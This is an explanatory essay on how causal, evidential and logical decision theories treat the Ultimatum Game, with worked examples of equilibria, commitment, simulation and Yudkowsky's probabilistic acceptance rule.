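# Logical Decision Theories in the Ultimatum Game

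## What is the Ultimatum Game, and why do decision theories disagree about it?

The Ultimatum Game is a two-player bargaining game over how to divide a sum of money. The Proposer offers the Responder a share, which the Responder accepts or rejects. If the Responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. They play once, with no counter-offers, and in the standard analysis each player cares only about how much money they get. Suppose the sum is $10 and offers come in whole dollars. If the Responder accepts an offer of $1, the Proposer gets $9 and the Responder gets $1.

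Economists have run the game as an experiment since the late 1970s. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) describes an experiment from that time in which graduate students at the University of Cologne played for a few marks and rejected almost a fifth of the offers. On the usual view, a Responder who wants money makes a mistake by turning any down. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, and its theories disagree about whether that view is right.

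The game models a common problem, which is how two people should share the gain from a trade when neither has anyone else to trade with. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an article from an online reference site, illustrates it with a used car. The only seller in town has a car worth $5,000 to her, and it is worth $8,000 to the only buyer. A sale creates $3,000 of value, and any price from $5,001 to $7,999 leaves both of them better off. At $5,001, the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $2,999. If they fail to agree on a price, neither gains anything. A buyer who credibly refuses to go above $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of the gain, the same share as $1 out of $10. The Ultimatum Game leaves out the haggling and concern for reputation found in real sales, but in both cases the seller can punish a low offer only by giving up her own gain.

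### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

Game theorists analyse the game in terms of strategies. A strategy is a plan for what a player would do in every situation that could arise, so the Responder's strategy includes a reply to every possible offer, even offers the Proposer never makes. Decision theorists call such a plan a policy.

The difficulty arises even when the Proposer has only two possible offers. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies this case as the Ultimatum Minigame, in which the players have, in effect, $4 to divide. The Proposer can make a high offer, which gives each player $2 and which the Responder accepts automatically, or a low offer, which leaves $3 for the Proposer and $1 for the Responder. The Responder's strategy therefore only specifies whether to accept a low offer. The table lists the Proposer's payoff first.

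| | Responder would accept the low offer | Responder would reject the low offer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer makes the high offer | $2, $2 | $2, $2 |
| Proposer makes the low offer | $3, $1 | $0, $0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. "Make the low offer" and "accept it" form one, since switching would drop the Proposer from $3 to $2, or the Responder from $1 to nothing. "Make the high offer" and "reject the low offer" form another. Here the Proposer would drop from $2 to nothing by switching, and the Responder gets $2 whether or not it plans to reject the low offer, because no low offer arrives. This remains an equilibrium if the Responder would accept the low offer with some probability y, as long as y is no more than 2/3. The low offer is then worth 3y dollars on average to the Proposer, which is no more than the $2 from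 the high offer.

The equilibrium with the high offer is odd because it depends on the Responder rejecting a low offer, which would mean choosing nothing over $1. Slides from the University of Chicago (2019) illustrate this with two countries. Country B will go to war if country A makes a demand, which deters A from making one. Planning to go to war is a best response for B only because A makes no demand. If A made one by accident, B would do better to give in.

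To exclude threats of this kind, game theorists use a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies are also optimal after every possible offer, including offers never made. Game theorists find it by backward induction, which starts from the last move. In the minigame the Responder moves last and prefers $1 to $0, so the Responder's strategy must be to accept the low offer. Knowing this, the Proposer makes the low offer. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the concept excludes the Nash equilibrium in which the Responder's strategy is to reject the low offer.

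The same thing happens with $10. For each whole-dollar offer from $1 to $9, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the Proposer offers that amount and the Responder would reject anything less. Lecture notes from UC San Diego call the threats behind such equilibria "not credible", since a Responder who cares only about money would lose by refusing any offer above zero. Backward induction removes nearly all of these equilibria. Collins, in *Sequential games*, finds two subgame-perfect equilibria when offers come in whole dollars: the Proposer offers $1 to a Responder who would accept any positive amount but refuse zero, or the Proposer offers nothing and the Responder accepts. If money were infinitely divisible, as in Osborne's version, only the second would remain, because a Proposer facing a Responder who accepts only positive amounts could always gain by offering less.

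Not all game theorists think subgame perfection predicts how people will play. Gale and colleagues argue that players who learn by trial and error can settle on equilibria that are not subgame perfect. But their argument is about predicting behavior, and it doesn't show whether a Responder who thinks clearly has any reason to turn down $1.

### Three ways to evaluate a choice

Subgame perfection requires the Responder to choose the reply with the highest payoff once the offer has arrived, treating the offer as fixed. Treating it as fixed is an assumption about how to evaluate choices, even though it seems too obvious to need a defence. Arbital traces this assumption to causal decision theory, the dominant decision theory in academic philosophy.

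Causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and logical decision theory (LDT) all rank options by expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

Let a be an act, x what the agent has observed so far, and o a possible outcome. U(o) is the value of that outcome to the agent, which in this game is simply an amount of money. P stands for probability and Σ for the sum over all possible outcomes. An agent who follows EDT chooses the act a with the highest value of

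Σ U(o) · P(o | a, x)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(o | a, x) is thus the probability that someone should assign to the outcome on learning that the agent observed x and did a. The agent treats its own act as a piece of news and picks the act that would be the best news.

An agent who follows CDT chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ U(o) · P(o | do(a), x)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. To apply it, the agent sets its act to a, recalculates everything the act would cause, and leaves everything else unchanged.

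The two formulas usually agree. The famous exception is Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because that choice indicates a 99% chance that the million is there, worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both. A CDT agent takes both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both adds $1,000 either way.

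EDT agents make more money in this problem, but they do badly in others. In an example from Arbital, a person is deciding whether to pet a cat. The parasitic infection toxoplasmosis makes people fonder of cats, so petting the cat is evidence of being infected. A vet has confirmed that the cat doesn't carry the parasite. An EDT agent may still refuse to pet it to avoid that evidence, even though petting the cat can't affect whether the agent is infected. Most decision theorists regard this as a mistake.

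LDT offers a way to take one box and also pet the cat. The agent chooses the best output for its own decision algorithm, wherever someone runs or predicts that algorithm. Let Q be the algorithm and let π be a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. The agent first finds the policy π with the highest value of

Σ U(o) · P(Q = π ▷ o)

and then, having observed x, performs π(x), the act that the policy assigns to x. "Q = π" is the statement that the algorithm's output is the policy π, and the triangle marks a supposition: P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o on the supposition that this statement is true as a matter of logic. The observation x does not appear in the sum at all. It comes in only at the end, when the agent looks up what to do.

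Yudkowsky and Soares explain the supposition with pocket calculators. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336. Neither causes the other's answer, yet it would make no sense to imagine one giving a different correct answer while the other stayed the same. A good predictor in Newcomb's problem is like a second calculator, since she works out what the agent's algorithm will do. An agent who imagines its algorithm choosing both boxes should therefore also imagine an empty box. The parasite doesn't compute the agent's algorithm, so the LDT agent holds the infection fixed and pets the cat. The reasoning is clear enough in simple cases, but no one has a general method for computing what would follow if an algorithm had a different output.

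### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

"Logical decision theory" is the name for the family of theories that share this idea. The first of them came out of discussions on the internet forum LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had been talking about a "timeless" decision theory without publishing it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, saw little hope that it would be published soon, so he wrote up his own proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, it appeared on 13 August 2009. Dai imagines the agent as a program that receives an input and returns an output. For each possible output, the program considers what would follow from returning it, in every process that runs the program or something logically equivalent to it. The program never explicitly revises its probabilities in the light of the input, which is why the proposal was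 later named "updateless decision theory". In the version in McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the agent scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input, and from then on only consults the best one.

Yudkowsky then published the theory that Dai had been waiting for, in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). A timeless agent also asks which output of its computation would lead to the best result, but it chooses an act for its current state of knowledge instead of a policy for all possible states. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, is a more formal statement. The equations in that paper compare acts, although Yudkowsky and Soares state in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies. The policy version, given by the formula with π above, matters most for the Ultimatum Game.

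### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how much the difference can matter. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She is selfish and cannot enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether a person is lying. Being left behind would be as bad for the man as losing $1,000,000.

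Once a CDT agent has reached the city, paying the driver would cost him $1,000 and cause nothing he wants, so he keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps it, because he already knows he is in the city and paying would give him no further evidence of that. Both agents can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver notices this and drives away.

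Now suppose that the man chooses a policy in advance, and that the driver misjudges 1% of honest passengers and 1% of dishonest ones. If his policy is to pay on arrival, he loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and his life in the other, an average loss of $10,990. If his policy is to keep the money, he loses his life in 99 cases out of 100, an average loss of $990,000. An updateless agent chooses the policy of paying and still follows it in the city, because arriving doesn't change its calculation. A timeless agent also pays. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes it as reasoning that if its algorithm's output in the city were "refuse", it would have died in the desert.

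The two kinds of agent act differently when the reward lies in a branch of events that the agent knows did not happen. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. But an agent that sees heads and updates on it gives the tails branch a probability of zero, so it considers only the request for $100. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that a CDT or EDT agent would have agreed in advance to pay but refuses when the time comes. A timeless agent that has updated on the coin also refuses, while an updateless agent pays.

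### A $1 offer already on the table

A Responder offered $1 is in a similar position to the man in the city. The Proposer has already made her offer and any prediction she based it on.

For a CDT agent, accepting causes a gain of $1 and rejecting causes a gain of nothing. It accepts.

The EDT agent also accepts, although it takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. An act can be evidence only about something the agent does not already know. In Newcomb's problem the box is opaque, so taking one box is evidence about what is inside. In the Ultimatum Game the Responder has already seen the $1 offer, so the probability that the Proposer offered $1 is 1 whether the Responder accepts or not. Accepting only adds a dollar to the Responder's payoff.

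Newcomb's problem changes in the same way if both boxes are transparent, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. An EDT agent who can see the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The Ultimatum Game would divide the two theories if the Proposer sealed her offer in an envelope and the Responder had to name a minimum before opening it. If the Proposer predicts well, naming a high minimum such as $5 would be evidence of a high offer, so an EDT agent would name one. A CDT agent would see no reason to, since the minimum could not change the offer. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem. An EDT Responder would have the same reason to pay for the envelope.

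An updateless agent responds to a $1 offer by considering which policy would have brought a better offer, rather than taking the offer as given. A Proposer who wants money and has worked out the Responder's policy beforehand offers $1 to a Responder who accepts every positive offer, and $5 to one who rejects anything below $5. The updateless agent therefore prefers the second policy. That policy requires rejecting $1, so if the Proposer offers $1 anyway, perhaps because she misjudged the agent, the agent rejects it and gets nothing.

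Subgame perfection rules out this threat because the Responder would not carry it out when the moment came. That is true of a CDT or EDT Responder, but an agent who consults the policy again at that moment and does what it requires would carry out the threat. Arbital argues that such an agent could hold out for $9, not just $5, against a CDT Proposer who knows for certain what kind of agent she is facing.

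LDT's argument for rejecting a low offer applies only when the Proposer's offer depends in some way on what the Responder would do. If a lottery machine had drawn the $1 offer, the offer would be the same under every policy, so rejecting it would only lose money. An LDT agent would take the dollar, as would agents following the other two theories. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories give the same answer whenever everything that correlates with the agent's act is an effect of that act.

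Many philosophers would say that rejecting the $1 offer is irrational even when the Proposer is an excellent predictor. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes a similar view of the transparent Newcomb problem. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million, but holds that taking both is still the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. The same reasoning applies to the $1 offer. People who would refuse it may well receive better offers, but this Responder did not, and refusing now would only lose the dollar.

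Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent should not need a contract to do what it would gladly have signed a contract to do. This point has some force against CDT in particular. Before the Proposer decides, a CDT Responder would want to bind itself to refuse $1, because that commitment would cause a better offer. Once the Proposer has offered $1, however, the Responder accepts. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, do not consider this inconsistency irrational, because the agent's situation has changed and so has the best thing to do. Their position is coherent, but a CDT Responder that cannot bind itself will get $1 from any Proposer who knows how it reasons.

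## What does a Responder gain by modelling a Proposer who predicts it?

How much a Responder can gain by reasoning differently depends on how the Proposer reasons. Suppose each player knows the other's algorithm and can work out what the other would do, and offers run from $1 to $9 in whole dollars. The table shows the outcomes of three pairings.

| Proposer | Responder | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
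|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | $9 | $1 |
| LDT | CDT | $9 | $1 |
| CDT | LDT | $1 | $9 |

Two CDT agents reach the split that backward induction predicts. The Responder would take any positive offer, and the Proposer knows it, so she offers $1. An LDT Proposer does no better against the same Responder, because $9 is already the most she can keep. The split reverses when a CDT Proposer faces an LDT Responder. (If both players follow LDT, each tries to shape the other's choice, and no one has proved what the outcome should be.)

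### How the LDT Responder gets $9

The LDT Responder compares policies by asking what each would lead the Proposer to offer. The relevant policies accept every offer at or above a threshold and reject all others. Against a threshold of $5, the Proposer gets nothing if she offers $4, keeps $5 if she offers $5, and keeps only $4 if she offers $6. She therefore offers $5, and she would likewise match any higher threshold up to $9, where she still keeps $1. She would get nothing whether or not she met a threshold of $10, so the Responder could not count on her to meet it, and its best policy is to reject everything below $9.

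The Proposer simulates the Responder on every possible offer and finds that it rejects every offer from $1 to $8 and accepts $9. She can keep $1 or nothing, so she offers $9. Arbital remarks that a CDT agent sees an LDT Responder as just a weird object in the environment that "irrationally" turns down money. Even if the Proposer sees it that way, she still does best by offering $9.

The Responder can reason about a Proposer who is simulating it without the calculation going on forever. It only needs to know that she will make whichever offer is best for her, given the replies she finds, so it doesn't have to simulate her simulation. Agents that search for proofs about each other's code can carry out the same reasoning formally.

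Arbital gives a similar example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing when the game will end. If both cooperate, each gets $2. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. An LDT player facing a CDT player can adopt the policy of cooperating in two rounds out of three as long as the other always cooperates, and defecting forever if the other ever defects. The CDT player goes along with this because it earns $4 every three rounds by doing so and only $3 by refusing, while the LDT player earns $7.

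### The predicted player leads

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and picks the best response. In the ordinary Ultimatum Game the Proposer leads, because the Responder can only react to an offer she has already made. A Proposer who predicts the Responder's policy becomes the follower, even though she still moves first, because her offer is a best response to that policy.

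*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) found the same reversal in a model of evolution. Players take both roles, each strategy specifies a high or low offer and a high or low minimum, and successful strategies spread. When Proposers know nothing about Responders, the population ends up making and accepting low offers. When Proposers know exactly which Responders would accept a low offer, and always make them one, the population ends up making and demanding high offers. Proposers learn this from a Responder's reputation, without needing to simulate the Responder. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021), which uses a more general version of the model, stresses that accepting low offers leads to worse offers only if Proposers can find out the lowest offer a Responder will accept.

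*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a more general result. It starts with a two-player game and lets one player, the simulator, pay a cost c to learn what the other player will do and make the best response. If c is negative, the simulator receives a subsidy for simulating. Simulating then beats every other option, because it brings the highest payoff available against whatever the other player does, plus the subsidy. The simulated player can therefore count on a best response to each of its actions, and it picks the action whose best response gives it the highest payoff. In every Nash equilibrium of this subsidised game, the simulated player leads by committing to an action, and the simulator follows.

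In the Ultimatum Minigame, the Proposer makes either a high or a low offer. If the Responder's policy is to accept the low offer, the Proposer's best response is to make it, and the Responder gets $1. If the policy is to reject the low offer, the Proposer's best response is to make the high offer, and the Responder gets $2. With subsidised simulation, the Responder chooses to reject the low offer, and the equilibrium with that offer disappears.

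The subsidy matters because, as Kovařík and colleagues also show, every equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomises survives if simulation is free or costs something. In the minigame, a Proposer who is sure that the Responder would accept a low offer has no reason to simulate it, and a Responder that is sure she won't simulate it has no reason to reject one. So the Proposer's ability to predict the Responder isn't enough to let it take the lead unless she actually uses that ability.

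A Responder may well end up worse off by modelling a Proposer who predicts her. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, subsidising simulation lowers the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the simulated player's from 1 to 2, even though the simulator is free not to simulate. Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, similarly concludes that cheap, reliable information about Responders' thresholds helps each individual Proposer but hurts the population of Proposers in the long run.

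The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The simulation must be perfectly accurate, and only one player can simulate the other. The simulated player must be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Otherwise a Responder could demand $9 in the simulation and accept anything in reality, and a Proposer who suspected this would ignore the simulation's result. The simulation must also reveal the result of any random choice. A Proposer could then foresee a Responder's coin toss and make a low offer exactly when the coin would come up "accept". *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies players who can hide such results.

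The simulator must also always make the best response to what it learns. In Newcomb's problem the predictor follows a fixed rule, as Kovařík and colleagues point out. A Proposer has her own money at stake and might refuse to adjust her offer to the policy she predicts. Arbital acknowledges that the LDT formula handles some opponents of this kind badly. Suppose a Proposer would offer $1 to a Responder who accepts everything, and nothing to any other Responder. The best policy against her is to accept everything, so a Responder using the formula settles for $1.

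### Offers that do not depend on the Responder

If no policy would change the offer, as with the lottery machine, a threshold only costs the Responder money. Suppose the roll of a die determines the offer, from $1 to $6. A Responder who accepts everything earns $3.50 on average. A Responder who rejects anything below $5 gets $5 or $6 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages about $1.83. Experiments with computer-made offers can test whether people accept whatever chance gives them.

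Some Proposers make offers that don't depend on the Responder's policy. A comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a post on an internet forum, describes a "5%-Bot" that always offers 5% of the sum without any thought. Even an updateless Responder should accept, because no policy would have brought it more. The example assumes that nothing further controls the bot. If the bot's owner chose 5% because she expected Responders to accept it, the offer does depend on their policies.

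A correlation between policies and offers is not enough to justify rejecting a low offer. Suppose that stubborn people mostly live in rich towns, where Proposers are generous to everyone. Stubborn Responders would receive better offers on average, but none of them would gain anything by turning down $1. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish such cases by asking when a CDT agent would want to bind itself in advance. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, it would bind itself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill that box. But if smoking were harmless, and a lesion in the arteries caused both cancer and a love of smoking, the same agent would not bind itself to give up smoking, because that wouldn't remove the lesion. Likewise, no one would want a contract that obliged them to refuse low rolls of a die, because it wouldn't change the rolls.

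In practice, it can be hard for a Responder to tell whether an offer depends on a prediction of its response. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers this the biggest open problem for functional decision theory and says no method exists for detecting from raw data what depends on an agent's decision procedure. A Responder who mistakes a die for a predictor loses money by rejecting low offers that its policy could not have influenced.

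### When the Proposer may not know the policy

Most Proposers are neither perfect predictors nor dice. Suppose the Proposer learns the Responder's policy with probability w, and otherwise assumes that it accepts everything and offers $1. A Responder with a threshold of t dollars, where t is more than 1, gets t if she knows its policy. If she doesn't, it rejects her $1 and gets nothing. Its average earnings in dollars are

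w · t

A Responder who accepts everything earns $1 whether or not the Proposer knows its policy. A threshold of t therefore earns more on average when w · t > 1, or w > 1/t. For a threshold of $5, the Proposer must have more than a 20% chance of learning the policy, while for $9 the chance need only exceed about 11%.

These are low requirements, but when w is low the Responder gets nothing in most games. With a threshold of $5 and a w of 30%, it earns $1.50 on average and gets nothing in seven games out of ten. In those seven, the Responder can tell from the $1 offer that the Proposer did not know its policy. An updateless Responder still rejects the offer, because if its policy were to accept $1, Proposers who did know the policy would offer $1 too.

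Poulsen finds the same tendency in an evolutionary model, where Responders get a larger share when Proposers are more likely to learn their thresholds correctly. But the figures of 20% and 11% depend on what a Proposer offers when she doesn't know the threshold. Nowak and colleagues note that most Proposers in human experiments offer 40–50% of the sum. If an uninformed Proposer offers $4, a Responder with a threshold of $4 always gets $4. Raising the threshold to $5 helps only if w exceeds 80%, and raising it to $9 only if w exceeds about 44%.

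The calculation also assumes that an informed Proposer will meet any threshold, however high. Poulsen and Tan (2006) tested this in *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* by letting Proposers find out, for free, the lowest offer their Responder would accept. In theory, a Proposer should look and offer that amount. Many chose not to look. Most of those who did look matched the Responder's minimum if it was half or less, but refused to offer more than half. Over time, more Proposers looked and more used what they learned to earn as much as possible, so their resistance may have been weakening with experience.

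Given this result, $9 seems like a bad demand to make of human Proposers. If fewer than half of informed Proposers would pay it, a Responder with a threshold of $9 earns less than $4.50 from them on average, compared with $5 for a Responder with a threshold of $5 if they all meet it.

### Could a causal agent do the same by committing?

One can object that the Responder's gain comes from commitment and has little to do with LDT. A CDT Responder would also bind itself to refuse low offers if it could do so before the prediction.

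*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes how this could work when the sum is $100. The Responder signs a contract to pay a friend $10,000 if she accepts anything less than $99.99. Accepting a low offer would cost her far more than it brought in, so she would reject it on purely causal grounds. A Proposer who knows about the contract offers $99.99 and keeps a cent. The Responder needs someone else to enforce the arrangement, because if she only vowed to throw her money away after accepting a low offer, she would have no reason to keep the vow once she had accepted. The Proposer can use the same strategy, and if the Proposer commits first to offering a cent, the Responder gains nothing by signing her contract afterwards.

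A computer program that plays on the Responder's behalf would serve as well as a contract if the Proposer could read it before making her offer. The choice of program would then cause the offer, so a CDT agent would submit a program that rejects everything below $9. An LDT agent would have followed that policy anyway.

Economists study this kind of gain without using LDT. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a proposer puts forward a policy, and a responder who may or may not be informed decides whether to approve it. In some equilibria an uninformed responder approves only some of the time. She would do better if she could commit to rejecting proposals whenever she was uninformed, because the proposer would then moderate his proposals more often. In some examples her commitment also benefits the proposer. In the Ultimatum Game, however, a Responder that raises its share from $1 to $9 gains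 the extra $8 at the Proposer's expense.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) helps to locate the disagreement by treating functional decision theory as a combination of updatelessness and an alternative notion of causality. Updatelessness matters only in games where an agent chooses a conditional policy, such as a reply to each possible offer. A contract can replace updatelessness for a CDT agent by changing what the agent would gain from accepting.

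Defenders of LDT reply that an agent may have had no chance to sign anything. Suppose the Proposer studies the Responder's algorithm on Monday, and the Responder first hears of the game when the offer arrives on Tuesday. Nothing the Responder signs on Tuesday can cause a better prediction on Monday. A CDT Responder receives $1, while an LDT Responder receives $9 without preparing. Yudkowsky and Soares add that binding oneself takes foresight and planning and can use up resources.

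Arbital also argues that a CDT agent who relies on commitments works against itself. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, such an agent would pay $10 to have an assistant threaten to shoot it if it took both boxes. If it unexpectedly got the chance after the prediction, it would pay another $10 to send the assistant away. Economists usually take it as a sign of irrationality when someone pays to throw a switch and then pays again to throw it back.

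A CDT agent could avoid much of this trouble by binding itself once, for all future games. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that, under CDT, an agent should change how it reasons about future dilemmas but keep using CDT in any already under way. It would then earn as much as an LDT agent in every game where the Proposer made her prediction after the change. The two would still differ in games where she made it before the change, as on that Monday. No one has shown how common such cases are, so the claim that LDT agents would end up richer in practice is unproven.

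Even an LDT Responder could gain from a public commitment if the Proposer might otherwise mistake it for a CDT agent. Arbital accepts that such commitments will remain useful, since people are often unsure what algorithm someone else is following.

The two sides agree on what each Responder earns when the Proposer reads its algorithm on Monday, but they disagree on whether those earnings show which choice is rational on Tuesday.

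## Why accept a low offer only some of the time?

A Responder that rejects everything below $5 does well when the Proposer knows its policy and adapts to it, but badly when she offers less for an innocent reason. Suppose she sincerely thinks a fair division gives the Responder $4.99, and offers that. The Responder rejects it, and together they lose $10 over a one-cent disagreement.

Accepting everything avoids this waste, but a Proposer who predicts that policy offers $1. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests a policy in between. Under this mixed-acceptance rule, the Responder decides which split it considers fair and accepts any offer of at least its fair share. It accepts lower offers with a probability just low enough that the Proposer gains nothing on average by offering less than that share. Yudkowsky's example uses $5 each as the fair split, based on the Shapley value, a standard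 formula for sharing joint gains.

### Finding the probability

Let s be the number of dollars the Proposer keeps and p the probability that the Responder accepts. She gets s dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise, so her average take is s · p. She can have $5 for certain by offering $5. A lower offer therefore brings her no gain if

s · p ≤ 5, which means p ≤ 5/s

If the Proposer offers $4, she keeps $6, and the Responder can accept up to five times in six. If she offers $1, she keeps $9, and the Responder can accept up to five times in nine, or about 56% of the time. In both cases she averages at most $5, which is what she would get from an even split, so she has no reason to prefer the low offer.

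Any smaller probability would also deter the Proposer, but the Responder's average payoff is (10 − s) · p, which rises with p, so the Responder does best to accept as often as the bound allows. Always rejecting a $4 offer also satisfies the bound, but it gives up an average of $3.33 that the Responder could have had without encouraging low offers.

The rule also deals with the disagreement over a cent. If a Proposer offers $4.99 and keeps $5.01, the Responder accepts with probability 5/5.01, or about 99.8%. The two players together lose about two cents on average, instead of the $10 they would lose if the Responder always rejected the offer.

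### What the exponent does

If the Responder accepts with a probability of exactly 5/s, the Proposer's average take is $5 whatever she offers. She gains nothing from greed, but she loses nothing either, and might ask for $9 on a whim. The Responder's average would then fall from $5 to 56 cents. To give her a reason to prefer the fair offer, Yudkowsky suggests a slightly lower probability:

p = (5/s)^1.01

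The Proposer's average take is then 5 · (5/s)^0.01, which is $5 when she keeps $5 and falls slowly as she keeps more. The table gives the results for whole-dollar offers, with her take shown to a tenth of a cent because the differences are small.

| Offer | Proposer keeps if accepted | Probability of acceptance | Proposer's average take | Responder's average take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.000 | $5.00 |
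| $4 | $6 | 83.2% | $4.991 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.2% | $4.983 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.2% | $4.977 | $1.24 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.2% | $4.971 | $0.55 |
| $0 | $10 | 49.7% | $4.965 | $0.00 |

(Yudkowsky gives $4.98 and $3.32 for the $4 offer, which are the results of rounding the probability to 83% before multiplying.)

A Proposer who offers $1 instead of $5 faces a penalty of only about three cents on average, while the Responder loses $4.45. This penalty is enough to deter a Proposer who cares only about money and calculates precisely, but it would hardly deter one who enjoys gambling or holds a slight grudge against the Responder.

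A larger exponent would deter such people better. With an exponent of 2, the Responder accepts a $4 offer 69% of the time, and the Proposer's average take falls to $4.17. But the Responder's average take from that offer also falls, from $3.33 to $2.78, even when the Proposer honestly believed that $4 was fair. Yudkowsky wanted to discourage greed while wasting as little as possible, so he suggested an exponent close to 1. He gives 1.01 only as an example, and his argument doesn't require that exact value.

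### Other ways to discourage low offers

The threshold rule and the mixed-acceptance rule give the same result against a Proposer who knows the Responder's policy and wants as much money as possible. She offers $5 and the Responder accepts. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about the mixed-acceptance rule, objects that publishing a schedule of probabilities cannot get a rational opponent to offer more than a fixed threshold would. The commenter adds that it may even tempt an over-optimistic opponent to make a low offer and hope to get lucky.

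The objection is correct about the offers of a well-informed, calculating Proposer. Mixed acceptance has an advantage only when a low offer arrives anyway, through a mistake, ignorance or a different idea of fairness.

Another simple rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered, so that the Responder has a 40% chance of accepting $4 out of $10. If the Proposer offers s dollars, her average take is s · (10 − s)/10, which is highest at s = 5, so she has no reason to offer less. Followed literally, though, the rule makes the Responder reject half of all $5 offers, so two players who agree perfectly about fairness get only $2.50 each on average.

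The Responder could fix this by accepting every offer of $5 or more and accepting lower offers with a probability equal to the share offered. The Proposer would then lose a lot of money by being greedy, but also by honestly disagreeing about what is fair. A $4 offer would bring her $2.40 on average and the Responder $1.60, less than half of what each gets from the same offer under Yudkowsky's formula. The Responder would accept a $1 offer 10% of the time, compared with 55% under the formula.

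A Responder might also hope to use the probabilities to get more than half. The commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why it shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. A Proposer facing that schedule does best to offer two-thirds of the sum, or $6.67, but the Responder accepts that offer only 44% of the time. Its average take is therefore $2.96, well below the $5 it could have had. Rejecting the offer that the schedule is meant to attract wastes money, which is why the mixed-acceptance rule always accepts a fair offer.

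### When the Proposer may not know the rule

If the Responder accepts low offers some of the time, she loses less by holding out for $5 against a Proposer who might not know her policy. Suppose again that the Proposer learns the policy with probability w and otherwise offers $1. Rejecting every offer below $5 then earns more on average than the $1 from accepting everything only if w is above 20%.

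Under the mixed-acceptance rule, the Responder still gets $5 when she knows. When she doesn't, it accepts her $1 about 55% of the time. Holding out therefore pays if

5w + 0.55(1 − w) > 1

which requires w to be above about 10%. At a w of 30%, the Responder averages $1.89, compared with $1.50 under the threshold rule, and it leaves with nothing in 31% of games instead of 70%.

The improvement is just as large when uninformed Proposers are more generous. If they offer $4, the w needed to justify holding out for $5 is 80% when the Responder always rejects lower offers, but only about 40% when it sometimes accepts them, because the Responder then still collects $3.33 on average from uninformed Proposers.

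### Dollars and utility

The bound of 5/s treats each extra dollar as equally valuable to the Proposer. What must not rise when she makes a low offer is her expected utility. If u(s) is the utility of keeping s dollars, and getting nothing has a utility of zero, the condition becomes

p · u(s) ≤ u(5), which means p ≤ u(5)/u(s)

Most people prefer a certain $5 to a coin toss for $10. Economists represent this risk aversion with a utility function that flattens out as the amount grows, commonly the square root. If the Proposer's utility is the square root of her payoff, the Responder can accept a $4 offer with a probability of up to √(5/6), or 91%, instead of 83%, and a $1 offer with a probability of up to 75% instead of 56%. The extra money from making a low offer is worth less to the Proposer, so a smaller risk of rejection is enough to offset it.

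The Responder must reject low offers more often to deter a Proposer who likes risk. If her utility is the square of the amount she keeps, the Responder can accept a $4 offer only 69% of the time. If the Responder accepted 83% of the time, she would do better by offering $4 than by offering the fair $5. In an extreme case, she owes $8 by tonight and has no use for any smaller amount. Keeping $5 is then worth nothing to her, so she would offer $2 if there were any chance of the Responder accepting it.

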